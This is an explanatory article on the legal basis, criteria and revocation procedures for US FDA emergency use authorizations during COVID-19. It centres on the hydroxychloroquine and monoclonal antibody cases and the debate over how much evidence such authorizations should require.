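# Revocation and restriction of COVID-19 emergency use authorizations

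## How emergency use authorizations are issued, restricted and revoked

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. FDA can grant an EUA on much less evidence than ordinary approval requires, and can withdraw it by letter. It authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 and revoked that authorization 79 days later. It also narrowed the permitted use of successive antibody treatments as the virus changed.

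Congress created the emergency use authorization (EUA) power after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, chiefly through the Project BioShield Act of 2004. According to *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), legislators had bioterrorism in mind more than a natural pandemic. FDA issued just over 20 EUAs before COVID-19 and more than 500 during it by October 2021, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. The earlier figure is approximate, since FDLI counts 22 for the 2009 influenza pandemic alone. The COVID-19 total includes masks, ventilators and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines and drugs, so treatments are only a small part of it.

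### The evidence behind an ordinary approval

To approve a new drug, FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. In practice that usually means randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in everything except the treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment.

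An observational study compares patients who received a treatment with others who did not. It is quicker to do but easier to get wrong. A drug that does nothing will look harmful if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients, and may look effective if they give it mainly to patients well enough to swallow tablets. Either kind of study can mislead if it includes few patients. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits their data. A small trial with a wide interval can fail to show a benefit without ruling one out.

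FDA can issue an EUA without waiting for such trials. *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA's guidance for companies and government bodies, states that the emergency standard requires a lower level of evidence than approval does.

### The declaration

FDA can issue emergency use authorizations only after cabinet secretaries take two steps. First, a secretary must find that a threat exists. The Secretary of Defense can find a military emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security a domestic emergency or a "material threat", and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose department includes FDA, a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans abroad. A significant potential for an emergency is enough. Second, the HHS Secretary must declare that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a class of products.

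The HHS Secretary made the finding for COVID-19 on February 4, 2020. The declaration for drugs and biological products (which include vaccines and antibodies) followed on March 27 (FDA, 2020). FDA's letter authorizing hydroxychloroquine is dated March 28.

According to FDA's *FAQs*, this declaration is separate from the better-known "public health emergency", which HHS announced in January 2020 and let expire on May 11, 2023. A public health emergency lasts 90 days at a time and makes grants and contracts available, but it does not allow FDA to issue EUAs. The declaration that allows FDA to issue them lasts until the HHS Secretary ends it, so COVID-19 authorizations continued after May 2023.

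On June 29, 2026, the HHS Secretary determined that the circumstances justifying emergency use of COVID-19 products no longer exist. The declarations for tests, respirators and other devices end on December 26, 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The declaration for drugs and biological products ends on June 29, 2027, when every EUA that still depends on it will lapse, regardless of the product's merits. Adolescents could then lose access to the antiviral Paxlovid, which has full approval for certain adults but is available to adolescents only through an EUA, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page. The notice periods are long because the law requires the Secretary to leave manufacturers enough time to take back or dispose of unapproved stock.

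### The criteria in section 564(c)

Once a declaration is in force, FDA may authorize a product only if it reaches four conclusions. They stand in section 564(c) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which readers will find in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* under the number 360bbb-3:

1. The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
2. Taking all the available scientific evidence together, FDA can reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" against that disease, whether as a test, a treatment or a preventive.
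3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

COVID-19 plainly met the requirement of a serious disease, and the disputes have been over whether products "may be effective". This standard allows for doubt twice, since FDA has to find only that it is reasonable to believe the product may work. The law calls for data from well-controlled trials only "if available". FDA also considers laboratory results, animal studies, case reports and uncontrolled trials, and it decides case by case how much evidence is enough, with no set minimum.

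FDA can ask for stronger evidence, and it did so for COVID-19 vaccines because they would go to millions of healthy people. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA center that regulates vaccines, told the National Academies workshop that his center had required clear and compelling efficacy in large late-stage trials. FDA set no such fixed standard for treatments. At the same workshop, Peter Lurie of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued for clearer guidelines and a stronger evidence standard. He said that, as far as he could tell, the flexibility had only helped bring products to market, but he acknowledged that outsiders do not know what FDA turned down.

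The comparison of benefits and risks is similarly loose, because it counts potential benefits along with known ones. Early in an epidemic, almost all the benefits are potential. A drug that doctors have used for decades against another disease then has an advantage over a new one, because its risks seem familiar even if nobody has measured them in patients with the new disease.

Only approved products count as alternatives, so one EUA does not prevent FDA from issuing another. FDA considers an approved product unavailable when supplies cannot meet the need, and inadequate when, for example, some patients cannot take it or the disease agent may be resistant to it.

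A company or a government body may request an EUA. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that buys and develops emergency medicines, requested the hydroxychloroquine EUA, and FDA's *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020) is a letter to BARDA's director. FDA may refuse a request even when a product meets all four criteria. The law also commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves US courts little room to review them.

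Hydroxychloroquine was already on the market, and US doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a purpose its approval does not cover, which is called off-label use. FDA's guidance gives two reasons why such a drug might still need an EUA. In an emergency, doctors may be unable to make the patient-by-patient decisions that off-label prescribing depends on, and an authorization often preserves protection from lawsuits. The hydroxychloroquine EUA also covered a particular supply, the tablets in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines. The law forbids FDA to use the conditions of an EUA to restrict a drug's approved uses. Revoking an approved drug's EUA therefore ends the emergency authorization but leaves the drug in pharmacies, and doctors can still prescribe it off-label.

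### Duties and liability

Every EUA comes with conditions. As far as the emergency allows, FDA must make sure health professionals and patients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant known and potential benefits and risks are, how much remains unknown, and what the alternatives are. It does this mainly through separate fact sheets for professionals and patients, usually a few pages long. Patients must also learn that they can refuse. The informed consent rules for medical research do not apply, because the law does not class treatment under an EUA as a clinical investigation.

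For an unapproved product, FDA must also require the manufacturer to keep records and require that adverse events (harms that follow treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them) be reported. For a new use of an approved drug, FDA may impose these requirements but does not have to.

Collecting data on whether the product works is optional in either case, and section 564 does not require anyone to run a randomized trial after an authorization is issued. This is a weakness in a system that relies on later evidence to correct early decisions. FDA encourages trials alongside an EUA. It must review each authorization periodically and, after a year, explain to the sponsor in writing what obstacles remain to approval. At the National Academies workshop, Nicole Lurie of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, described the responsibility for producing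 evidence as murky, especially after an EUA.

Protection from lawsuits comes from a different statute, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It lets the HHS Secretary issue a separate declaration that protects those who develop, make, distribute or administer an emergency product from injury claims, except in cases of willful misconduct. Products under an EUA are among those that qualify. Supporters of the Act thought companies would not produce lightly tested products without this protection. According to FDLI, opponents saw the Act as a favor to the drug industry at the expense of injured patients. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the COVID-19 protection to December 31, 2029, two and a half years after the last drug EUAs lapse.

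### Grounds and procedure for revocation

Section 564(g)(2) allows FDA to revise or revoke an EUA on any of three grounds:

- (A) the emergency circumstances behind the declaration no longer exist;
- (B) the product no longer meets the criteria for issuing an EUA;
- (C) other circumstances make the change appropriate to protect public health or safety.

Congress put the section into this form in 2013. The earlier text covered revoking an authorization but not revising one, and it lacked ground (A).

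Ground (B) makes an authorization nearly as easy to revoke as to issue. FDA can act when it can no longer reach one of the conclusions it reached at the start, for instance that the product may be effective. It does not have to prove that the product harms patients or even that it fails. FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization on this ground.

Ground (C) is a catch-all. FDA's list of events that could fall under it includes a bad factory inspection, reports of serious side effects, new data suggesting that the product does not work, and a request from the sponsor. Some of these would also support revocation under (B). The agency has used (C) even when nothing was wrong with the product. In August 2025 it revoked the EUAs of the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) cited the spread of immunity in the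 population and the availability of approved vaccines for many of the same people, and stated that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision.

All three grounds say that FDA "may" act. If the evidence turns against a product, no deadline forces the agency to respond.

Revoking an EUA takes few steps. FDA can start the process itself, based on its periodic reviews or new data, or the sponsor can request it. In the hydroxychloroquine case, FDA consulted BARDA, which had requested the authorization. FDA revokes an EUA by sending the sponsor a letter, and the revocation can take effect on the letter's date. Section 564 does not provide for a hearing or a waiting period. By contrast, withdrawing an ordinary drug approval can take years, because FDA must normally give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing.

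Under section 564(f)(2), an unapproved product remains authorized after an EUA ends for any patient who received it while the EUA was in force, to the extent that the patient's own physician finds continued use necessary. In its hydroxychloroquine letter, FDA repeated this assurance for hospitalized patients who had already received the drug. The rule matters for a course of tablets but has little effect on a treatment given as a single infusion.

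FDA must also "promptly" publish each revocation and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but some notices have appeared months later. The hydroxychloroquine revocation of June 15, 2020 appeared there on September 11. FDA revoked the authorization for Janssen's vaccine on June 1, 2023 but did not publish the notice, *Revocation of Emergency Use of a Biological Product During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), until October 2024, over sixteen months later. These delays did not keep any product in use, since the revocation letters had already taken effect, but they make the Federal Register a poor guide to what doctors may use on a given day. FDA does not have to publish revisions there, only post them on its website.

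### Restriction, and revocation at the maker's request

FDA can revise an EUA so that nobody may receive the product, even though the authorization stays in force. It did this with most of the COVID-19 antibody treatments. A monoclonal antibody is a manufactured protein that binds to one site on a target, which for these treatments is the spike protein the virus uses to enter cells. A variant is a version of the virus with mutations, and if these change the binding site, the antibody may no longer attach. Laboratories check for this with a neutralization test, which measures how much antibody it takes to stop the virus from infecting cells. They often report the result as an EC50, the concentration that produces half of the drug's maximum effect, so a sharp rise in EC50 means the drug is weaker against that variant.

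Variants spread unevenly and can recede, so FDA limited authorizations by region instead of revoking them outright. The terms prohibited use in regions where resistant variants were common. As those variants became dominant, the agency could stop a product's use region by region until it was no longer authorized in any of them. FDA could lift the limit if a susceptible variant returned, whereas after a revocation the maker would need a new EUA.

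Much later, on December 13, 2024, FDA formally revoked the EUAs for four such products at their makers' request: Regeneron's REGEN-COV, GlaxoSmithKline's sotrovimab, Eli Lilly's bebtelovimab and AstraZeneca's Evusheld. FDA's letter to Regeneron (2024) cites ground (C) and notes that REGEN-COV was not authorized in any US region when the company made its request. Regeneron agreed in a letter to doctors, *REGEN-COV Emergency Use Authorization Voluntary Revocation* (2024), that using the drug was not medically appropriate "at this time". According to Reuters' *US FDA revokes authorisation for four Covid antibody drugs*, the drugs had expired and the companies did not plan to offer them in the United States again.

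Revocation dates are therefore a poor measure of how quickly FDA acted. FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorization when it changed its mind about the drug, but the revocations for these four antibodies were a formality for expired stock. FDA told health professionals in a bulletin that all four had already been unauthorized for use in patients for more than a year.

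## Three judgements of early authorization with fast withdrawal

FDA's handling of COVID-19 treatments drew three different judgements. The agency's leaders defended it, arguing that in an emergency a regulator should act on the evidence it has and change course when better evidence arrives. Critics in medicine, law and consumer advocacy accepted the need for speed, but held that withdrawing an authorization quickly does not excuse granting it on weak evidence, and that FDA should have insisted on a minimum of evidence. Some doctors and Republican politicians objected to the withdrawals themselves. They thought FDA had taken away treatments that might have helped and should have left the choice to doctors, patients and states.

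### Acting early and correcting course

Stephen Hahn, who led FDA from December 2019 to January 2021, gave the plainest defense of the policy. In a June 2020 speech, shortly before FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization, he acknowledged that the agency had weighed risks and benefits on data "that might not be as robust" as usual. He added that FDA was constantly re-evaluating these decisions and that people should embrace this and not criticize it, according to *Hahn Defends Using Less 'Robust' Data During COVID* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. By then FDA had reversed some early authorizations for COVID-19 tests. When FDA then revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization, Pink Sheet's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn's 'Move Fast, Course Correct'* presented this as the same approach applied to a drug.

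In Lemonada Media's *Inside Trump's FDA (with Stephen Hahn)*, a podcast interview from early 2021, after he had left office, Hahn compared FDA to an emergency room doctor who treats a patient without a full history or all the scans, because the patient could die waiting, and changes the treatment as results come in. He also explained why FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine. Doctors were prescribing the drug for themselves and their colleagues, patients who took it for lupus or rheumatoid arthritis were having trouble getting it, and researchers needed supplies for trials. The federal stockpile held donated tablets, but HHS lawyers advised that FDA could release them only under an EUA or a permission for investigational use. Janet Woodcock, then head of FDA's drug center, made the decision, and Hahn said he fully supported it.

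Most of these reasons concern supply and liability, and they would apply equally to a drug that did nothing. Hahn cited one French study of hospital patients as evidence of benefit. He expected any effect to be small, so only large randomized trials could detect it. FDA therefore wrote the authorization narrowly and planned to collect data on how patients fared, so it could reconsider as the results came in.

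The emergency room comparison holds only if the missing results will arrive. A doctor can get them by ordering the scan. FDA tried to learn from prescription and outcome records, but Hahn conceded that he could not call those efforts successful. He credited RECOVERY, a large British trial that reported in June 2020, with the answer, and said the United States had been unable to produce such data as quickly. By his own account, FDA corrected its decision using evidence from another country's trial, which did not depend on the US authorization.

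Three FDA center directors made a similar case at the National Academies workshop in October 2021. The moderator, Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins, asked Patrizia Cavazzoni, by then head of the drug center, whether the center should set a minimum standard of data for treatments, given the criticism of the hydroxychloroquine authorization. She replied that people should judge the decision in context. "There was no standard of care, patients were dying in hospitals," she said, and no treatment was in sight. FDA had authorized the drug only for certain hospitalized patients who could not join a clinical trial, and it revoked the authorization when new data showed that the drug no longer met the criteria. Cavazzoni saw revocations as a strength of the system because they showed that the agency could change its thinking in response to data.

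Marks, the head of the vaccine center, pointed out that Congress had designed the law for potentially more destructive disasters, such as chemical warfare, which require flexibility. He found it hard to set standards in advance because each emergency is unique, and he wanted "minor redecoration not renovation." He said FDA had made some errors, but science had ultimately corrected them. Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the center for medical devices, agreed that flexibility had been invaluable. He acknowledged that the emergency standard allows more uncertainty, but said "we deal with uncertainty all the time."

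To get more tests into use, Shuren's center let manufacturers certify certain products themselves and notify FDA. Poor tests reached the market, and some officials promoted bad antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy before FDA could have them removed. Although Shuren was one of the three directors who defended flexibility, he concluded that tests should not enter the marketplace "sight unseen" and wanted a minimum check before release.

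Early authorization had much better results for vaccines and monoclonal antibodies. Dave Chokshi, New York City's health commissioner, told the workshop that the vaccine EUAs had saved hundreds of thousands of lives compared with waiting for full approval. Cavazzoni's slides for the National Academies reported that monoclonal antibodies had cut the risk of hospitalization or death by 65 to 90 percent in trials with high-risk patients, and that health workers had given at least 1.2 million courses. These are strong arguments for acting before full approval. But FDA had clinical trial results for the vaccines and the antibodies when it authorized them, so their success does little to justify an authorization based on the evidence available for hydroxychloroquine.

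### A minimum of evidence

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, agreed with Hahn that in an emergency it makes sense to move quickly and change course quickly, but she objected to FDA's initial reliance on laboratory data and anecdotal clinical reports. She told Pink Sheet that scientists do not call such reports data sets: "the plural of anecdote is 'anecdotes' not 'data.'" The only justification she could see for making the drug widely available at once was President Trump's "good feeling" about it.

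Some specialists had objected within three weeks of the authorization. Jesse Goodman and Luciana Borio, both former FDA chief scientists, wrote in JAMA in April 2020 that widespread use of such drugs amounted to "ill-advised and uncontrolled human experimentation", as quoted in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Pressure to Endorse Use of Unproven Drugs for COVID-19 Threatens Public Confidence* (2020). "Uncontrolled" means without a comparison group, so thousands of patients can take a drug without anyone learning whether it helped. FDA also had little experience with emergency authorizations for drugs. According to RAPS, Benjamin Rome and Jerry Avorn of Harvard noted that FDA had issued only one before in a public health emergency, for the influenza drug peramivir in 2009, and that some 1,200 to 1,500 patients received it.

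An authorization can cause harm that revoking it does not undo. In *Emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 should never have been issued*, published on the day of the revocation, Lurie credited FDA with taking a fresh look at the data but asked why it had acted on "such skimpy evidence" in the first place. He also asked how many promising drugs had gone unstudied while researchers pursued hydroxychloroquine, and wrote that a number of patients had apparently died from its effects on the heart. He gave no figure for either harm, and the harm from neglected research is very hard to measure because nobody knows what the researchers would have found.

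In a 2020 JAMA article excerpted by Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center, Thomson and Herschel Nachlis argue that authorizing the drug and then revoking the authorization significantly harmed public health and FDA's "credibility and influence". The article's title applies the lesson to vaccines, which FDA had not yet authorized and which would need public trust. Part of the damage came from a misunderstanding. *Transparency too little, too late*, a commentary on Canada's drug regulator, notes that many news reports and presidential tweets called the authorization an "approval", which gave people an inflated idea of how well the drug worked.

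In *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2021), Parasidis, Berman and Zettler make a further argument that bears on the core of Hahn's defense. They accept that FDA faced a hard choice between delaying an effective product and releasing one that might prove unsafe or useless, but warn that an authorization can slow or prevent the research needed to judge the product and its competitors. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to enter a trial in which they may receive a placebo. If many of them stay out of trials, a premature authorization delays the evidence needed to correct it. FDA had tried to prevent this by reserving the stockpile tablets for patients who could not join a trial.

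In August 2020, FDA authorized convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from recovered patients, on weak evidence. In the observational data it relied on, patients treated early died less often than patients treated late. The physician Ashish Jha (2020) told a Senate committee that, without a randomized trial, nobody could tell whether early plasma helped or late plasma harmed.

The vaccines are the critics' best evidence that a higher standard need not rule out speed. Besides large late-stage trials, Marks's center required public meetings of its outside advisers and closer safety monitoring after release. Companies met those requirements within a year of the pandemic's start, and the early authorizations that Chokshi credited with saving lives met this stricter standard. Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, told the National Academies workshop that emergency and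 conditional authorizations had worked better for vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better. The comparison is limited because patients in intensive care cannot wait for a trial to finish as healthy people can.

Steve Joffe, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that Congress had meant to allow weaker evidence, but asked in Pink Sheet "just how much weaker is still strong enough?" If FDA had settled that question internally, he said, outsiders could not see it. In the same article, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard proposed three principles: FDA should be very clear when its data are suboptimal, recognize that some studies are too bad to support a decision in any circumstances, and revise its decisions as quickly as it made them.

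The last of these led Kesselheim to criticize FDA for being too slow. Before the revocation, an FDA spokesperson said the agency would use ongoing clinical trials to make future decisions about hydroxychloroquine, and Kesselheim replied that the standard should be the same for changing a decision as for making it. FDA had authorized the drug on almost no evidence, and now wanted definitive trials before it would reconsider. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen also thought the bar for revocation was too high.

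Their point is fair, but acting on whatever evidence is available is also risky. One of the studies that then counted against the drug was an analysis of 96,000 patients in *The Lancet*, which KVIA reported as linking the drug to deadly heart problems. The journal retracted the study within two weeks because nobody could verify its data. If FDA had revoked the authorization because of that study, it would have made the right decision for a bad reason, and the drug's defenders would have had a legitimate complaint.

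By the October 2021 workshop, the two sides were closer than their language suggested. According to Cavazzoni's slides for the National Academies, the drug center had generally issued EUAs when it had early, interpretable results from at least one adequate and well-controlled trial. This was in practice a minimum standard, which the hydroxychloroquine authorization would have failed. The two sides still disagreed about whether to make it binding. Lurie thought an open-ended standard allows political pressure and might explain FDA's uneven performance. Borio believed FDA had authorized some treatments prematurely, but she did not want Congress to narrow the agency's powers. Parasidis and colleagues proposed requiring more exacting studies before authorization and better assessment afterward. FDA already has the power to do both, so part of the proposal could go ahead without Congress.

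A binding minimum would have done little harm in the case of hydroxychloroquine. RECOVERY reported its result about ten weeks after the authorization, and until then doctors could have prescribed the drug off-label through ordinary pharmacies, as many did. A minimum would do more harm with a new drug that patients can get only through an EUA. If such a drug works, people who could have been saved die during each week of waiting for a trial, which remains the best argument for leaving FDA some discretion.

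### Leaving the choice to doctors and states

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons (AAPS), a doctors' organization, sued FDA on June 2, 2020, while the hydroxychloroquine authorization was still in force, seeking wider access than the EUA allowed. Announcing the suit, AAPS (2020) argued that FDA had approved the drug as safe 65 years earlier, that other countries were using it for early treatment and prevention, and that more than 150 million donated doses were reserved in the national stockpile for hospital patients. Some hospitals were returning tablets because they could not use them effectively. AAPS called the EUA's narrow terms, which Cavazzoni later cited in FDA's defense, "irrational hoarding by government".

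The suit failed without a ruling on the drug. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the group had not plausibly shown an injury to any of its members. The judges also explained that federal law regulates how manufacturers distribute drugs and leaves the regulation of doctors to the states. In a separate suit, a judge refused an emergency order to a Kansas man who complained that he and his elderly father could not safely attend church or a political protest without the drug. Walsh (2020), in *Courts Reject Demands to Force FDA to Approve Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*, observed that neither plaintiff seemed to have an answer to FDA's main point, that doctors were free to prescribe the drug off-label.

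Three Republican senators, Ron Johnson, Mike Lee and Ted Cruz, gave a partial answer in a letter to Hahn dated August 18, 2020, which is included in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Johnson, Lee, Cruz Call for Explanation into FDA's Emergency Use Authorization Decisions* (2020). They wrote that some states had restricted doctors from prescribing the drug and pharmacies from supplying it. Arkansas and Kansas had cited FDA's revocation when updating their guidance, and Arkansas advised against the drug for outpatients as well as hospital patients. The senators argued that doctors "must be free to make the best medical and treatment decisions for their patients". However, the states were exercising their own powers, so leaving the matter to them would not always have given doctors more freedom.

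*Statement of Harvey A. Risch, MD, PhD* (2020), a Yale epidemiologist's testimony to the same Senate committee that November, gives the fullest medical argument. Risch said that the virus multiplies in the first phase of COVID-19, and that the pneumonia that brings patients to hospital comes later. A drug that acts on the virus might work in the first five days and fail afterward, so he considered it invalid to apply results from hospital patients to outpatients. He cited seven non-randomized studies in which high-risk outpatients who took the drug early had at most about half the rate of hospitalization or death. He argued that randomized and non-randomized studies usually agree, and that doctors should act on non-randomized studies when waiting would lead to deaths. On safety, he cited 65 years of use and an Oxford study of more than 900,000 users with rheumatoid arthritis.

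Hahn's recollection gives some support to the distinction between early and late treatment. He said in the Lemonada Media interview that FDA had thought hydroxychloroquine, if it worked, would work better in outpatients early in the disease. FDA nonetheless authorized it only for hospital patients, for whom it expected less benefit. Trials in hospital patients were therefore the right evidence for revoking that authorization. Risch's objection applies to FDA's later refusal to issue a new authorization for early treatment.

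Doctors at Henry Ford Health System in Detroit had asked for the new authorization, and FDA turned them down on August 10, 2020. Their study had reported better survival among patients who received the drug early in a hospital stay. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Recent hydroxychloroquine study draws criticism from medical community*, critics noted that the study was not randomized and that the treated patients were also more likely to receive steroids, which improve the chance of recovery. The weakness in Risch's general argument is that even if randomized and non-randomized studies agree on average across many treatments, a particular non-randomized study can be badly wrong, and this is difficult to detect without a randomized trial.

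In a second letter (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2020), the senators asked where the law requires randomized trials for an EUA. FDA had authorized the drug in March without any, but had refused the Henry Ford request for lack of them. Risch called this an "egregious double standard" compared with FDA's treatment of remdesivir and the antibodies. In its reply, FDA (2021) conceded that the law does not specifically require controlled trials, but said that it must have confidence in the evidence and that randomized trials might be the only way to get a reliable answer about early treatment. It summarized two randomized trials in outpatients. Neither found a clear benefit, though one was too small to determine the effect on hospitalization.

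FDA has the stronger legal argument here. The statute requires it to consider trials "if available", and trials had become available between March and August. Risch countered that six outpatient trials, each too small on its own, showed a benefit when he and his colleagues pooled them. His co-authors on that analysis included John McKinnon, the Henry Ford doctor to whom FDA addressed its refusal, and Joseph Ladapo, who later became Florida's surgeon general.

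In January 2022, FDA restricted Regeneron's and Eli Lilly's monoclonal antibodies because they appeared not to work against omicron, then the dominant variant. Ladapo again argued for doctors' choice, saying in the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor DeSantis Condemns Biden Administration's Haphazard Decision to Revoke Authorization* (2022) that doctors need treatment options to make the best decisions for their patients. Governor Ron DeSantis complained that FDA had acted "without a shred of clinical data" and forced doctors to choose between treating patients and breaking the law. His office also objected that the order took effect immediately, without warning to states, and that more than 2,000 Floridians lost appointments on January 25 alone.

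The demand for choice had more practical force here than with hydroxychloroquine, because the antibodies had no ordinary approval and doctors could not prescribe them off-label once FDA restricted them. The original trials could not show that the antibodies worked against omicron, since their patients had caught earlier variants. This weakens the case for applying Kesselheim's principle in DeSantis's favor, even though FDA had authorized the antibodies on clinical trials and was withdrawing them on laboratory tests. PolitiFact agreed with DeSantis that clinical data had not driven the decision, but noted that the manufacturers acknowledged the problem with omicron.

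At a public discussion that Florida's governor held two days after the restriction, Kenneth Scheppke of the state health department contrasted "this study on cells" with excellent outcomes in real patients. *It's Not Disheartening, It's Disgusting* (Florida Governor's Office, 2022) also quotes David Farcy, an emergency physician in Miami, who estimated that fewer than 5 percent of about 1,000 high-risk patients had needed hospital admission after treatment. Without a comparison with similar untreated patients, it is unclear how much of that low rate was due to the drug and how much to many infections being mild. Farcy himself said that doctors needed prospective data, from studies that follow patients from treatment onward.

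### The facts that divide them

These disagreements are partly about values, such as how much risk a patient may choose to take. But they also depend heavily on what happened after each decision, beginning with whether the authorization produced the evidence needed to correct it. Cassidy, Dever and colleagues (2020), in *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, write that the EUAs for remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine "led to" follow-up in randomized trials, but the timing alone doesn't show that the authorizations caused the trials. Cavazzoni acknowledges in her slides that few of the trials launched in the pandemic were large enough to give usable answers, so it matters which trials did, who ran them, and whether an authorization helped or hindered them.

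The defense of FDA also depends on the triggers for withdrawal having been accurate. A regulator can leave a useless drug in use for too long, as Kesselheim and Carome feared, or withdraw a useful one by mistake, as Risch and DeSantis alleged. The trigger was mainly clinical evidence for hydroxychloroquine and mostly laboratory tests for the antibodies. The hardest case is sotrovimab, an antibody that some researchers thought still worked in patients after FDA had withdrawn it.

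It is also unclear how closely use of the products followed FDA's decisions. Alex Azar, the HHS Secretary, seemed to think the hydroxychloroquine revocation opened the way to broader use, according to Pink Sheet, while Arkansas and Kansas took it as a reason for caution. Axios' *DeSantis fumes over FDA interference* (2022) reported that Florida closed all its antibody sites after the January 2022 restriction. If doctors had already stopped using a product, or kept using it anyway, the timing of FDA's decision mattered less than its defenders and critics assumed.

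Finally, acting early and correcting later requires a regulator that is free to do both. Hahn said in May 2020 that FDA's decisions were "rooted in science and data", and Marks told the workshop that openness and outside advisers protect the agency from interference. Yet Hahn later acknowledged to the House Select Subcommittee that a White House adviser had improperly pressed him to reissue the hydroxychloroquine authorization. Republican governors also applied pressure. In December 2021 the federal government paused shipments of the two antibody products over doubts about their effectiveness, then resumed them after the governors complained. FDA restricted the products' use a month later.

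## The evidence that authorized hydroxychloroquine and the evidence that ended it

FDA issued the EUA for hydroxychloroquine on March 28, 2020, based on laboratory experiments, a brief report from China and a small French study. It had no randomized trial to rely on. It revoked the EUA on June 15, partly because of new trials and partly because its scientists had reconsidered the laboratory evidence. FDA (2020) explained both decisions in a memorandum attached to the revocation letter.

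### The case for authorization

The EUA covered two related malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and the older chloroquine. Their malaria doses and side effects are similar, so FDA treated evidence about one as evidence about the other. Laboratories in China had found that both drugs stopped the virus from infecting cells in a dish at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses.

The Chinese clinical report on 100 patients stated that chloroquine improved patients' condition and cleared the virus better than what FDA could describe only as "an unspecified control". A reader could not tell who the comparison patients were or how doctors had treated them.

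The French study was the only evidence about hydroxychloroquine itself in patients. Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille gave the drug to 26 hospital patients and compared them with 16 who did not take it. On the sixth day, 14 of the 20 treated patients in the analysis (70 percent) tested negative for the virus, including all six who also received the antibiotic azithromycin. Of the 16 controls, 2 (12.5 percent) tested negative.

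The researchers did not assign treatment at random. The controls were patients at other hospitals or patients who had refused the drug, and they may have differed from the treated group in ways that affected how fast they cleared the virus. The researchers also left six treated patients out of the analysis because they had stopped treatment early. Three of them had gone into intensive care and one had died. Counting all six as failures would lower the clearance rate from 70 to 54 percent. More seriously, the study measured virus in swabs. If it had measured death or admission to intensive care, 4 of the 26 treated patients would have counted as failures.

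On April 3, six days after the EUA, the society that publishes the journal stated that the article fell below its expected standard, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020). The society was particularly concerned about how the researchers had selected patients. The journal did not retract the article until December 2024. It could not confirm that the team had ethics approval before enrolling its first patients, and three of the authors had raised concerns with the journal about how the article presented and interpreted the results. The retraction played no part in FDA's decisions, but the weaknesses in the study's design were visible from the start.

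FDA inferred that hydroxychloroquine might help patients because the drug blocked the virus in a dish, the authorized dose seemed to deliver enough of it to the lungs, and two reports suggested that patients who took it cleared the virus faster. Based on experience with other viral diseases, FDA considered it reasonable to expect that patients with less virus would do better. None of this evidence showed that patients who took the drug were more likely to survive.

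FDA also counted the treatment guidelines of other countries, including China and South Korea, in the drug's favor. These added little because, as FDA acknowledged in its authorization letter, they rested on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". On safety, the agency cited long experience with both drugs, though it noted in the letter that researchers had studied their safety only for the approved uses. In its questions and answers for the public, FDA said that without a group of similar untreated patients, nobody could know whether the patients in the clinical reports would have improved anyway.

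The memorandum also addresses why FDA limited the drug to hospital patients. FDA wrote that these patients were probably more likely to benefit than people with mild illness at home, and that doctors could watch them more closely for side effects. Hahn later recalled the opposite expectation, that the drug would work better early in the disease. The memorandum is probably the better guide to the agency's reasoning because it was written in 2020, while Hahn's account comes from an interview the following year.

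FDA's internal review from March became public only through a lawsuit by BuzzFeed News. The review described the basis for the EUA as "minimal data" and stressed the need for controlled trials, according to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020).

### Why the authorized dose was too low

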